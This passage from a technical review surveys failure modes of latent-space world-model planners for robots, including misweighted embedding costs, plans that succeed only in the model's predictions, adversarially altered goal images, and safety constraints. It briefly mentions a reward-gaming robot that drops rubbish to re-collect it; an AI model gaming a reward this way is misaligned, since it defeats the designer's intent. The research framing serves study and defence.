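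After further training on the task, the whole system also predicted the next steps in instructional videos. It got all three next steps right in 27.9% of cases on one dataset, compared with 21.8% for the previous best method. On a second dataset the two were nearly level, at 13.5% and 12.0%.

Five people compared 550 pairs of plans and chose the plan in each pair that they would rather follow. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, VLWM with the critic scored highest at 1261. Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger general model, scored 1099. The datasets' reference plans, which were written by human annotators and often incomplete, scored 952.

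The paper's headline figure of a 27% gain from searching needs more caution. It matches the difference between ratings of 1261 and 992, but according to the paper's description, the plans rated 992 had the highest cost among the candidates. The figure therefore compares the plans the critic ranked best with those it ranked worst, and an ordinary first attempt would probably fall somewhere between them. Some of the highest-cost plans are nonsense, including a fish curry with transition metal in it. The critic also makes mistakes at the low-cost end, where its top-ranked plan for a tapping gun inserts a new head before removing the old one.

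### What words leave out

Goals set in words most obviously lose exact positions, because a phrase such as "next to the box" covers many of them. LAGO solves this in a simulator by using coordinates, but a person in a kitchen doesn't know the cup's coordinates, and the model learns what the numbers mean only from demonstrations labelled in the same way. VLWM's written states may mention where things are, but seldom as precisely as a gripper requires. A short phrase can be enough to choose a shelf, and a photograph or a measured position can then guide the last few centimetres.

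Negation is harder to express with these costs. "Don't put the cup on the laptop" allows every ending except a few, and no single goal embedding can represent "anywhere else". A planner can satisfy the instruction by aiming at one allowed place, but that goal is much narrower than the instruction. Instructions such as "without spilling" concern how the goal is reached, so a cost on the final state can't enforce them. VLWM's critic takes every step as input and could penalise a spill if the model predicts it and includes it in its text output.

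A text encoder must also place "the cup is in the box" far from "the cup is not in the box", although the sentences differ by only one word. The rewording test for LAGO can't measure this because every rewording keeps the original meaning. No experiment with LAGO or VLWM tests negated instructions separately.

People also rarely mention what should stay as it is. Someone who asks for the cup in the box expects the plates to stay intact, but a picture with a broken plate may fit the caption equally well. Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues recognise that users' goals are short and leave out details of the final state, so VLWM generates an interpretation of them. However, its predicted states describe only the objects that an action changes, so if the model omits the broken plate, the critic cannot penalise the damage.

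LAGO handles this better in one respect. It predicts its subgoals from the current embedding, so a plate that stays put in the expert runs will usually stay put in the predicted goal. But the cost of moving the plate depends on how much the embedding changes, so a large harmless shadow could get a higher cost than a small crack.

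## Goals that the embedding misstates

A goal photograph includes details that a written description leaves out, but it doesn't show which of them matter. The embedding distance weights every detail according to how the encoder represents the scene. If those weights don't suit the task, a planner can predict accurately and still pursue the wrong outcome.

### A block and an arm

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the position of a block and the position of the robot's arm. The goal image shows the block at 10 and the arm at 5, so z_g = (10, 5). The person who took the image wants the block at 10 and doesn't care where the arm is. The planner compares two plans, and its forecasts for both are exact.

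| Plan | Predicted end (block, arm) | Squared distance to the goal | Block in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | 0² + 4² = 16 | Yes |
| B | (7, 5) | 3² + 0² = 9 | No |

The planner picks B and leaves the block three units from its target. A better predictor wouldn't change this choice. The search didn't cause this error either, although a search can cause a different one by finding plans whose forecasts are wrong.

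If the two positions had separate weights, the cost would be

C = w_b(b − 10)² + w_a(a − 5)²,

where b and a are the final positions of the block and the arm. Plan A would cost 16w_a and plan B 9w_b, so the planner would pick A whenever w_b was more than about 1.8 times w_a. A real embedding has no number labelled "arm", so nobody can simply set w_a to zero. Hu and colleagues call a direction's average contribution to the squared distance its metric leverage, and show that it equals twice the variance of the embeddings along that direction. Whatever varies most in the embedding therefore counts most in the cost, whether or not it matters for the task.

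One option is to specify a goal only for the object. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) describes planners that observe a scene as a set of 3D points. A small network predicts a goal embedding from a target pose and the current embedding, which it uses to fill in whatever the target leaves unspecified. On the cube task, where the target doesn't specify the arm's pose, planning toward this embedding worked about as well as planning toward a full observation of the goal. Without the current embedding, success fell by up to 10 percentage points. The method doesn't need an observation of the goal, but the predicted embedding still includes some arm pose, and that pose still affects the distance to the goal.

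### Irrelevant content dominates the distance

In *DOCK*, Liu and Ding (2026) measured how much each part of the image contributes to the cost. From each of 360 states in robot-arm tasks, they ran 300 candidate action sequences in a simulator, which ruled out prediction error. They then compared the resulting images with the goal image, using the patch vectors of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2.

Patches on the manipulated object contributed 2.8% of the distance used as the cost, patches on the robot 33.1%, and background patches 64.1%. The rank correlation between this cost and the true remaining error was only 0.026. Background patches can contribute so much even with a fixed camera, probably because the encoder computes each patch's vector from the whole image, so a moving arm also changes the background patches' vectors.

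Sakib and colleagues placed the arm and the object independently in Meta-World scenes to see how each affected the image distance. In all nine object tasks, shifting the hand by 5 cm changed the distance far more than leaving the object just far enough from its target to fail the task. Yet a linear readout of the same patch vectors could locate the object to within the success tolerance.

The embedding can also give more weight to the object that matters for the task. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that moving the block in Push-T by one pixel shifts LeWorldModel's embedding by 0.82 on average, and moving the pusher by one pixel shifts it by 0.28. If these rates applied to the example above, plan A would have a cost of about 1.3 and plan B about 6.1, so the planner would correctly choose plan A.

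This seems to conflict with the low correlation of 0.13 that Hu and colleagues reported between embedding distance and task state on Push-T. Bhosikar and colleagues reproduced that figure and attributed it mainly to distance flattening out for far-apart states. Among the closest 5% of pairs, the correlation was 0.41.

As a remedy, Liu and Ding trained a network to read the object's position from its patch vectors, so that the planner can minimise the object's distance to its target in metres. They needed no hand-made position labels, because an object held by the robot moves with the gripper, and the robot's joint angles show how far the gripper has moved. They trained it on about 404,000 such displacements from 9,951 recordings of the arm carrying objects.

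The table shows how many of 21 placement tasks each cost solved, with the robot either removed from the images or left visible.

| Cost | Robot removed | Robot visible |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 8 | 3 |
| Patch by patch, limited to the object | 3 | 1 |
| Average of the object's patches | 9 | 5 |
| Centre and size of the object's outline | 10 | 7 |
| Learned object distance | 15 | 12 |
| True object distance | 15 | 15 |

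Masking out the rest of the image did not help by itself. The learned distance did as well as the true one when the robot was not visible in the image. The training recordings came from the same 21 scenes, but the cost also ranked candidate plans well in new layouts with unfamiliar objects. The simulator supplied the object's outline and executed the candidate plans, but a real robot would have to find the outline itself and rely on a learned predictor.

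**Changed backgrounds and moving distractors.** Irrelevant content can also change between training and use. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, tested DINO-WM with new backgrounds and with coloured dots that move around without affecting the task. Their own model adds an encoder that shrinks each DINOv2 patch vector from 384 numbers to 32. Its training loss is

L = (‖w − w′‖₂ − γ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖₂)²,

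where w and w′ are the new embeddings of two recorded states, a and a′ are the recorded actions, T is the predictor and γ is a constant below 1. The loss pulls two states together if they lead to similar next states. This kind of equivalence is called bisimulation. Two images that differ only in their background should end up close together, because the background doesn't affect what an action does.

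To prevent collapse, Toso and colleagues require the embeddings to stay spread out in every direction except the one with the most variance. In the pretrained encoders they examined, that direction mostly represented the background.

The success rates below are calculated from the reported baseline rates and relative drops. Each condition has 50 start-goal pairs. "Varied" is DINO-WM trained with altered backgrounds in 40% of its data.

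| Condition | PointMaze: DINO-WM | PointMaze: varied | PointMaze: JEPA-Bisim | Push-T: DINO-WM | Push-T: JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original background | 80% | 82% | 78% | 48% | 36% |
| Slight change | 72% | 82% | 80% | 38% | 36% |
| Colour gradient | 60% | 82% | 76% | 38% | 36% |
| Large colour change | 56% | 68% | 86% | 14% | 32% |
| Large colour gradient | 48% | 64% | 78% | 24% | 32% |
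| Moving distractors | 78% | 82% | 82% | 12% | 30% |

Varying the training backgrounds protected the planner against mild changes but not large ones. JEPA-Bisim was stable throughout. It did worse than DINO-WM on Push-T with the original background, but with only 50 trials, that gap could be chance. Both Push-T models learned from only 1,000 samples, which may be why moving dots ruined planning there but hardly mattered in PointMaze. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cost function, because a new background also gives the predictor unfamiliar input.

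The bisimulation loss has its own risk because it treats anything that doesn't affect motion as irrelevant. If the task is to press a switch until a lamp turns green, the encoder might discard the lamp.

To test an existing encoder for this problem, one can encode the same state twice with different irrelevant content and compare the distance between the embeddings with the distance a meaningful change produces. Bhosikar and colleagues came across this problem in Reacher when their renderer drew the chequered floor slightly shifted. The squared distance between the embeddings of two images of the same arm pose was 223, while turning the arm by 0.4 radians (about 23°) produced a squared distance of only 193. When the goal image had the shifted floor, the success rate fell from 56% to between 27% and 30%.

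### Too little of the frame responds to actions

In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that the number of pixels a small object covers was not what made it hard to plan with. They built SLIM, a simulated task in which a small round pusher must reach a coloured zone or push one of several small objects into it. Under random actions, 0.37% of the image changes per prediction step, compared with 0.64% in Push-T, where the large block moves whenever the pusher touches it.

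LeWorldModel solved 98% of Push-T trials but only 3 of 1,200 SLIM trials. On SLIM, its embedding had lost information about the scene's moving parts. A network that estimated the pusher's position from the embedding was off by 163 pixels on average, about the same error as always guessing the middle of the position's range. All candidate plans also received nearly the same cost.

The forecasts were also bad, so the problem isn't only in the cost. But the training loss does little to reveal it, because prediction is easier when the encoder ignores objects that rarely move.

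Doubling the radius of the objects barely affected the share of the image that changes, and the planner still failed all 400 trials. When Strohm and colleagues made the objects lighter and the pusher larger and faster, that share rose to 1.65% and the success rate rose to 53%.

One remedy is to train a small network to infer the action from the embeddings before and after it, so that the encoder has to keep whatever the action changed. This raised average success from 0.3% to 34.8%. Most of the gain came from trials that only require moving the pusher, where success reached 99%. On the easiest pushing trials, success was 24%, but always moving in one well-chosen direction already gives 20%. On harder pushing trials, it was 16%, compared with 0% when ignoring the goal. When the recorded actions were shuffled, so that the network learned from wrong answers, success stayed near zero. Applying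 the remedy to a frozen DINOv2 encoder gave only 16.3%, so the gain depends largely on changing the encoder.

A check that needs only recorded images can detect this failure. The predictor forecasts the results of 32 random actions from one embedding, and the check divides the variance of those forecasts by their mean squared distance from the starting embedding. If the ratio is close to zero, the predicted outcome hardly depends on the action. The ratio was 0.0004 for the original model and about 0.6 after the repair. All of the 28 trained configurations with a ratio below about 0.05 failed to plan, but those above it succeeded in from 1% to 83% of trials. A low ratio is therefore a reason to reject a model, but a high ratio is only weak evidence that the model will plan well.

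The threshold may not carry over to other measures of the same property. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) used the plain average distance between forecasts for different actions in FourRooms, a 13-by-13 grid world. Adding 30 moving distractor cells cut this distance from about 1.28 to 0.002, and a standard predictor then reached 57% of goals. A predictor that forecasts the action's effect separately from the rest of the scene had forecasts just as close together, but it still reached more than 90% of goals.

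### The goal state never occurred in training

Li, Fei and colleagues also found a failure that their usual measurements did not detect. Their FourRooms episodes ended as soon as the agent reached the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded transitions started from the goal cell, and the encoder never learned to represent that state properly.

When the agent stood on the goal, a position readout placed it 10.5 cells from its true position, compared with an error of about 0.005 cells everywhere else. No predicted plan could end at the planner's representation of the goal, and the success rate was 0%. Prediction, rollouts and position readouts all looked perfect in testing because the test data was missing the same cases as the training data.

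Letting the agent walk through the goal while collecting data fixed the problem. Success rose to 100% for both versions of the model and every random seed, while the other measurements stayed the same.

Recordings of real tasks may well include few frames of the finished state, since people naturally stop the camera when the job is done. If the simulator or a person knows where the objects are in the goal image, a readout of the image's embedding should give the same positions. Without a readout, searching the training data for frames that resemble the goal image can at least show whether the encoder was trained on anything like it.

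### Different states with nearly the same embedding

In the block-and-arm example, suppose the encoder stores the block's position at a tenth of its true scale. The goal embedding is then (1, 5). A plan that leaves the block untouched at 0, with the arm at 5, has the embedding (0, 5) and a cost of only 1. Plan A has a cost of 16, even though it puts the block exactly in place.

The embedding still contains the information about the block, since a readout can recover it by multiplying the first number by ten. Hu and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover the task state perfectly even when the correlation between embedding distance and state distance is arbitrarily close to zero.

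Testing whether a readout can recover the state and whether embedding distance follows it shows whether to change the encoder or the planner's cost. If a readout can't recover the state, as in SLIM, the information is missing, and no new cost on the same embeddings can bring it back. The encoder needs different training or another input, such as a second camera. If the readout works but embedding distance doesn't follow the state, the planner can use a different cost. In TwoRoom, that cost was based on decoded position, though Singh points out that this relies on a state simple enough for a linear readout to recover.

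Retraining the encoder can address both problems. *PhyLatent* (2026) adds three kinds of training to LeWorldModel. One keeps the embedding stable when only the scene's appearance changes, another keeps physically different states apart, and the third shapes the forecasts for different actions. Hu and colleagues object that training an encoder to make the state readable doesn't ensure that the state affects the distance, so SCALE trains the distance itself.

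### Small changes to the goal image

Tampering with the goal image can also mislead the planner. Bhosikar and colleagues deliberately altered goal images on Push-T by amounts too small to see, which cut LeWorldModel's success from 87% to 32% over 300 episodes. Random noise of twice the size had no effect, so a test with ordinary camera noise would not reveal the weakness. With larger but still faint changes, the block ended up nearer to a false target than to the true one in 65% of episodes.

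The drop was similar in TwoRoom (86% to 38%) and Reacher (61% to 30%), but smaller on the cube task (70% to 54%). In 73% of the cube episodes, the cube was already close enough to its target at the start, so a misleading goal could do less harm.

LeWorldModel can detect some unexpected events by comparing its forecasts with the next camera image. It can't check the goal image this way because it never forecasts that image. A separate readout registered the false block position in most of the altered images, so comparing a readout with what a person sees in the image might expose the change. Bhosikar and colleagues didn't test this or any other defence.

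The experiment assumes an attacker who knows the encoder's weights and can edit the image file. This is a narrower threat than a misleading object on the table, and it matters most for planners that use publicly released encoders and accept goal images from other people.

### A cost term that nobody wrote

In reinforcement learning, a misspecified reward usually contains a human error. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of rubbish it picks up may drop the rubbish and pick it up again. The designer can read the reward, find the faulty term and change it.

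In the block-and-arm example, the preference for the arm comes from how far the encoder's embedding moves when each part of the scene changes. Training determined this before anyone chose the task. The photograph shows the block in the right place, and the formula is an ordinary squared distance, so neither has an error to fix.

Engineers therefore can't tell from the code which parts of a scene will most influence the planner, and have to measure this for each encoder and scene. The same distance formula gave the manipulated object 2.8% of the distance in Liu and Ding's tests but weighted the block more heavily than the pusher in Push-T. Retraining the encoder or moving the camera could change these weights without any edit to the cost.

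The remedies return some of the choices to people. SCALE users have to list the state variables that matter, and users of Liu and Ding's cost have to say which object to place. Those choices can be wrong in the same way as a written reward, but people can at least read and correct them.

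## Plans that succeed only in the model's predictions

In the block-and-arm example, the planner chose the wrong plan even though its forecasts were exact. A planner can also fail when its cost suits the task, if the predictor wrongly forecasts success for some plans and the search picks one of them. A longer search can make the result worse because it finds more of these plans.

### Why a longer search can give a worse plan

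Suppose a planner compares two kinds of plan. Nine in ten are familiar, meaning they resemble the recordings. Each familiar plan has a true cost of 8, and its predicted cost differs from this by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The rest are unusual. Each unusual plan has a true cost of 12, and its error has a standard deviation of 3 because the recordings contain little like it. The table shows the expected lowest predicted cost in each group.

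| Plans compared | Familiar plans | Unusual plans | Usual choice | True cost of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 12.0 | Familiar | 8 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 7.4 | Familiar | 8 |
| 9,000 | 4.2 | 2.4 | Unusual | 12 |

The predictor's errors average zero in both groups, but choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost favours plans whose cost it happens to underestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The same problem occurs when engineers train a policy against a learned reward model, whose score can keep rising after the real quality has started to fall.

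CEM can make the effect stronger because similar plans tend to have similar prediction errors. When CEM draws new candidates around a plan whose cost is underestimated, many of the candidates' costs are underestimated too.

### Adversarial plans on released models

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) compares plans that succeed only in the model's predictions to adversarial images, whose pixels have been adjusted until a classifier confidently mislabels them. When the model predicts that a plan will reach the goal, the paper calls the plan genuine if it does so when executed and adversarial if it does not.

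In one experiment, CEM ran for 30 rounds, and its current plan was executed after every round, always from the same start. On the Wall task with DINO-WM, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the cost computed from an image of the actual final state rose after round 11. At round 10, the difference in true cost between two candidate plans was on average 85% of the predicted difference. At round 20, it was only 44%, so by then CEM was choosing mostly on prediction error.

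The adversarial rate is the share of problems that the final plan fails to solve, among those solved by the plan from at least one round. The table includes JEPA-WM, another released model of the same kind.

| Model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 64 of 122 (52%) | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | 64 of 137 (47%) | Not tested |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 15 of 104 (14%) | 35 of 110 (32%) |
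| LeWorldModel, Cube | 25 of 152 (16%) | 25 of 151 (17%) |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 15 of 178 (8%) | Not tested |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | 12 of 165 (7%) | 13 of 185 (7%) |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | 3 of 48 (6%) | Not tested |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 0 of 46 | Not tested |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0 of 50 | Not tested |

The rate alone doesn't prove that the predictor was at fault, because a misstated cost could also lead the search away from a good plan. But on Wall, Cube and TwoRoom, the true cost rose late in the search, which suggests that the predictor was at fault there.

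Earlier work had described CEM as fairly robust to such errors. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between predicted and true cost in PointMaze for gradient descent but almost none for CEM. Tian and colleagues' CEM planner also lost no problems in PointMaze, but this robustness doesn't carry over to Wall.

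Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. The dot moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions, which DINO-WM also uses. The model therefore predicts only half the true change in position for each action, and the adversarial plans contain actions that are too large. The usual validation loss looked normal because the validation data had the same wrong labels.

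These plans are also hard to detect from the model's predictions. The researchers tested how well various scores could tell failed plans from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and no other score exceeded 0.63. Nearly all the adversarial plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as real images are, so a check for strange-looking endings would miss them.

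### Recovering the actions from the forecast

A planner can check its forecast against the planned actions. If the forecast shows the dot moving three units but the planned action is a move of six, the two don't match. In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) train an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers the action from the states before and after it. They apply it to each predicted transition and add the difference between the inferred and planned actions to the planning cost. They report better planning across four world models and six tasks, and the same accuracy as the ordinary planner with much less computation.

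The method needs transitions that determine the action, but the models Tian and colleagues studied predict only one embedding per block of five actions, and different blocks can produce the same transition. For example, the blocks (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) move a dot equally far along one axis. A network trained to recover each action would output roughly the average of all such blocks, so the method would penalise the second block even if the forecast is correct. In TwoRoom, such a network did no better than always guessing the mean, while one trained to recover the sum of the block explained 96% of the variation.

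Their round-trip check therefore compares sums:

r = mean over blocks of ‖R(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − sₜ‖²,

where sₜ is the sum of the planned actions in block t, and R is the sum that the network recovers from the embeddings predicted before and after it. The planner then minimises

C + β · (σ_C / σ_r) · r.

Here σ_C and σ_r are the standard deviations of C and r among the current candidates, which put the two terms on the same scale, and β sets the weight of the check. Suppose an adversarial plan has C = 1 and r = 4, a genuine plan has C = 3 and r = 0.5, and the total weight on r is 1. The totals are 5 and 3.5, so the planner now picks the genuine plan. The check only has to be larger for adversarial plans by more than the predictor's error in their favour, so it can help even if it doesn't recognise them reliably.

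The network trains in minutes on recorded transitions, the world model stays frozen, and planning takes 0.2% to 3.1% longer. The next table compares how often the final plan succeeded without replanning when Tian and colleagues used CEM with the check and with other remedies.

| Remedy | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Stop the search early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
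| Clip actions to the recorded range | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Recover each action, as in ACID | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| Recover the sum of each block | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Correct the position labels and fine-tune | 82% | Not needed | Not needed |

On Wall, the check lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. With MPPI on JEPA-WM, it raised success from 56% to 94%. The result in the "recover each action" row comes from the researchers' own network trained with ACID's target, so it applies to that target rather than to Seo and colleagues' full system.

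Replanning reduces the benefit of the check. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%, but on Wall it barely changed success, from 88% to 89%. The released Wall settings stop each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse, and a second plan can correct the first. Recovering each action lowered success on Wall to 76%.

The check can also lower success when the planner rarely produces adversarial plans. Success fell from 67% to 52% on Push-T with JEPA-WM and from 100% to 92% in PointMaze with DINO-WM. When there are few bad plans to remove, the penalty probably rejects good ones instead, so it makes sense to measure the adversarial rate on about 50 separate problems before adding the check. On Reacher, where CEM lost almost half the problems it had solved, the check raised success only from 37% to 41%. Reacher's actions are joint torques, whose effects don't simply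 add up.

Recovering actions also gets harder as the gap between states grows. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) trains a similar network, and when the states were ten steps apart, the network's predictions on Cube and Push-T were far worse than always guessing the mean action.

### Clipping actions and penalising disagreement

Clipping is the simplest remedy, but it removes only plans with extreme actions. It lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the recorded range, and the rate stayed at 16%. The adversarial plans there combine ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts. Clipping can also exclude useful actions, which may be why the success rate fell on TwoRoom even though the adversarial rate fell from 7% to 1%.

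Penalising disagreement among several predictors relies on the predictors making different mistakes. This is reasonable when the errors come from a lack of data, because separately trained networks tend to disagree there. The penalty works less well when all the predictors learn the same error from the data, as they probably did from the wrong labels on Wall. Training and running several predictors also takes more computation.

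The penalty is also the opposite of the exploration bonus that Feng and colleagues used to find a hidden fridge. A planner that must both explore and avoid unreliable predictions needs a way to decide when to prioritize each.

### Retraining the predictor

One way to correct the predictor is to train it on plans that succeeded only in its predictions. Agrawal and colleagues used gradient descent to find plans, executed them in a simulator, added the resulting outcomes to the training data and continued training. They compared this with adversarial fine-tuning, which needs no simulator. This method slightly changes the embedding and action in each recorded transition, in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the predictor to still give the recorded outcome.

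The base model is DINO-WM. The first three columns of results use gradient descent with replanning.

| Task | No retraining | Planner-made trajectories | Adversarial fine-tuning | CEM, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | Not tested | 76% | 66% |

Training on planner-made trajectories helped only in PointMaze, and even there it did not reduce the gap between predicted and true cost. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced the gap and made the cost change more smoothly with the actions, so gradient descent encountered fewer poor local minima. With this fine-tuning, gradient descent matched or beat CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. Performance can fall if the altered inputs are too far from the recorded ones.

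Data generated by the planner may still help elsewhere. Lee and colleagues used it as part of their remedy for stalled planners, though their result doesn't isolate the effect of the retraining. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) instead trains the predictor to compare the recorded action with alternatives, and reports planning costs closer to the executed outcomes.

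Bad position labels need correcting before fine-tuning. On 50 Wall problems, DINO-WM had a 42% success rate after fine-tuning on the original labels and 84% after the same fine-tuning on corrected labels.

### Letting a policy propose the plans

A planner can also avoid a long search by having a policy propose a few plans and using the world model only to choose among them. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can still compare plans after a search has exploited the model's errors. The study used a frozen three-level H-JEPA model in AntMaze and executed eight candidate plans from each of 300 saved simulator states.

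| Source of the candidates | Rank correlation, predicted and true error | Best plan chosen | True error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Similar states in the recordings | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Policy given the goal | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

Guessing would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the model's rankings were useful for recorded and proposed plans but not for plans from its own search. The search had optimised all eight of its plans for low predicted cost, so the remaining differences in predicted cost were probably mostly error. The recorded plans were the easiest to rank but led to worse outcomes, because they were not aimed at the current goal.

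Comparing plans also requires less accuracy from the predictor than improving them. As with a learned cost-to-go, an error that is the same for every plan doesn't change their ranking, but gradient descent changes the actions and can move toward plans whose cost the model underestimates by more. In AntMaze, the first 10 gradient steps lowered the true error from 25.3 to 23.0, but by 90 steps it had risen to 23.4 while the predicted error kept falling.

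CriticJEPA trains its policy on recorded segments, using the state each segment reached as the goal. At every level of the hierarchy, the policy turns random noise into different candidate plans, and the frozen model selects the one with the lowest cost. An optional refinement takes a few gradient steps from each candidate and penalizes moving away from it. The AntMaze results below are averages over three separately trained world models.

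| Planner | Success | Computation per episode (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA with gradient search | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no comparison | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Cheapest of many proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Cheapest after five refinement steps | 89.1% | 5.11 |

Using the model to compare plans clearly helps here, since a single proposal did much worse. On two-level Push-T, success rose from 43.3% with gradient search to 52.0% with selection and 57.3% with refinement. On the cube task, one proposal solved every trial without the model comparing plans, so the success came from the policy. With the two-level cube model, five refinement steps with a smaller set of proposals lowered success to 92.0%.

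As with Xiang and Liu's subgoal network, learned proposals make the planner less flexible because they reflect recorded behaviour. Using a proposal only as the starting point for CEM restores some flexibility, since the search can move away from it. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning*, starting CEM this way raised average success from 61.5% to 73.0%.

### Telling a bad forecast from a misstated goal

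When a plan with a lower predicted cost fails, the failure alone isn't enough to identify the cause. In one scene from *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), a learned planner succeeded with four updates but failed with eight, even though the extra updates lowered the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3. The paper lists prediction error, the distance measure and later decisions as possible causes.

To separate them, an engineer can score the plan twice, as Lee and colleagues did for stalled planners: once on the forecast, and once on an image of the real ending after executing the whole plan without replanning. If the task failed, the two costs suggest where to look:

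| Cost of predicted ending | Cost of observed ending | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Predictor |
| Low | Low | Planning cost or encoder |
| High | High | Search, or a goal beyond the rollout |

Evaluations should also compare the predicted and observed embeddings directly, because two different outcomes can be equally far from the goal. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) uses the mean squared difference between the two embeddings for models that predict both actions and future observations. A difference caused by a moving shadow may not matter to the task, so it helps to look at the images too.

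Testing many candidate plans gives stronger evidence than testing one. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) compares how candidates rank by predicted cost and by observed cost. It also measures how much the lowest-cost 10% in the two rankings overlap, because CEM depends on those candidates. Both costs come from the model's own encoder, so good agreement doesn't show that low-cost plans complete the task, which has to be checked separately.

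When both costs are high, scoring a known solution can show whether the search caused the failure. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) did this on 64 pushing tasks. In nearly all the failures, the expert's actions had a lower predicted cost than any of the 900 CEM candidates. The search had missed a good plan that the model scored better, so a longer or better search could help in those cases.

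## Adding constraints and safety costs

So far, the planning cost has described only the goal. A person who has a robot arm carry a cup across a table usually also has rules for the movement, such as "without spilling" or "keep 10 cm from people". These rules apply along the whole path, so the planner has to check every predicted step. It can then add a penalty to the cost of a plan that breaks a rule, or reject the plan. Alternatively, a separate filter can override unsafe actions just before the robot executes them.

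### Penalties and their weight

With a penalty, the cost might be

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖₂² + λ · Σₜ max(0, 10 − dₜ),

where dₜ is the predicted distance in centimetres between the arm and the nearest person at step t, and λ is the penalty's weight. Suppose the planner compares three plans, each of which comes close to a person's hand at one step only:

| Plan | Distance from the hand | Goal cost | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 | Total, λ = 10 |
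|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the hand | 4 cm | 2 | 8 | 14 | 62 |
| Narrow detour | 9 cm | 8 | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| Wide detour | 15 cm | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

With λ = 1, the straight path's goal score outweighs its penalty, and the arm passes 4 cm from the hand. With λ = 2, the arm still passes a centimetre too close. It keeps the full required distance only when λ is above 3.

That threshold applies only to this scene. If another encoder made every goal cost ten times as large, the planner would again choose the straight path at λ = 10. A huge weight avoids this, but then a single false alarm can outweigh any progress and stop the robot.

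*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) reports this kind of trade in a policy trained with DreamerV3. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The reward included a penalty for knocking over a red block, and the researchers had tried various weights for it. The policy still knocked over at least one red block in 36% of 50 trials.

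### Rejecting plans

Rejecting plans that break the rule requires no penalty weight. The planner discards both plans that come within 10 cm, however well they score. But early in a search, every sampled plan may break the rule, which leaves the planner no valid plan to improve.

Averaging can also produce an unsafe plan. The cross-entropy method returns the mean of its best plans. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean may hit it, even though every plan in the batch was safe. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the averaged plan as well as the sampled ones.

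Rejection also depends on a sharp threshold, which is risky when a learned model estimates the danger. For this reason, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, prefer to make risky actions less likely rather than reject them outright. If an action is predicted to exceed the agent's safety budget by x, the agent multiplies that action's weight by e⁻ˣ. If it samples one action within the budget and one predicted to exceed it by 2, it picks the second 12% of the time. Soft weighting and strict rejection performed similarly in most of their benchmarks, which test reinforcement-learning policies rather than latent-space planners.

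### From centimetres to embeddings

The distance dₜ in the example is a physical quantity, but the planner only has predicted embeddings. It therefore needs a learned network that either decodes positions from an embedding or classifies the embedding as safe or unsafe. Errors in this network can hide a safety violation. If the decoded positions give a distance of 12 cm when the true distance is 8 cm, the penalty is zero at any weight, and a planner that rejects unsafe plans would still accept this one. The search makes this worse because it favours plans whose danger the networks underestimate.

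The embedding may not even contain the needed information. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a simulated task in which the planner steers a red ball to a target while a white ball bounces around. Embedding distance had a rank correlation of 0.40 with differences in the white ball's position and about zero with differences in the red ball's. The planner reached targets four steps away in 1.1% of trials.

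To fix this, they add a small network that has to recover the objects' positions and sizes from the embedding during training. Its loss also trains the encoder and the predictor, so both have to preserve this information. The success rate rose to 92.4%.

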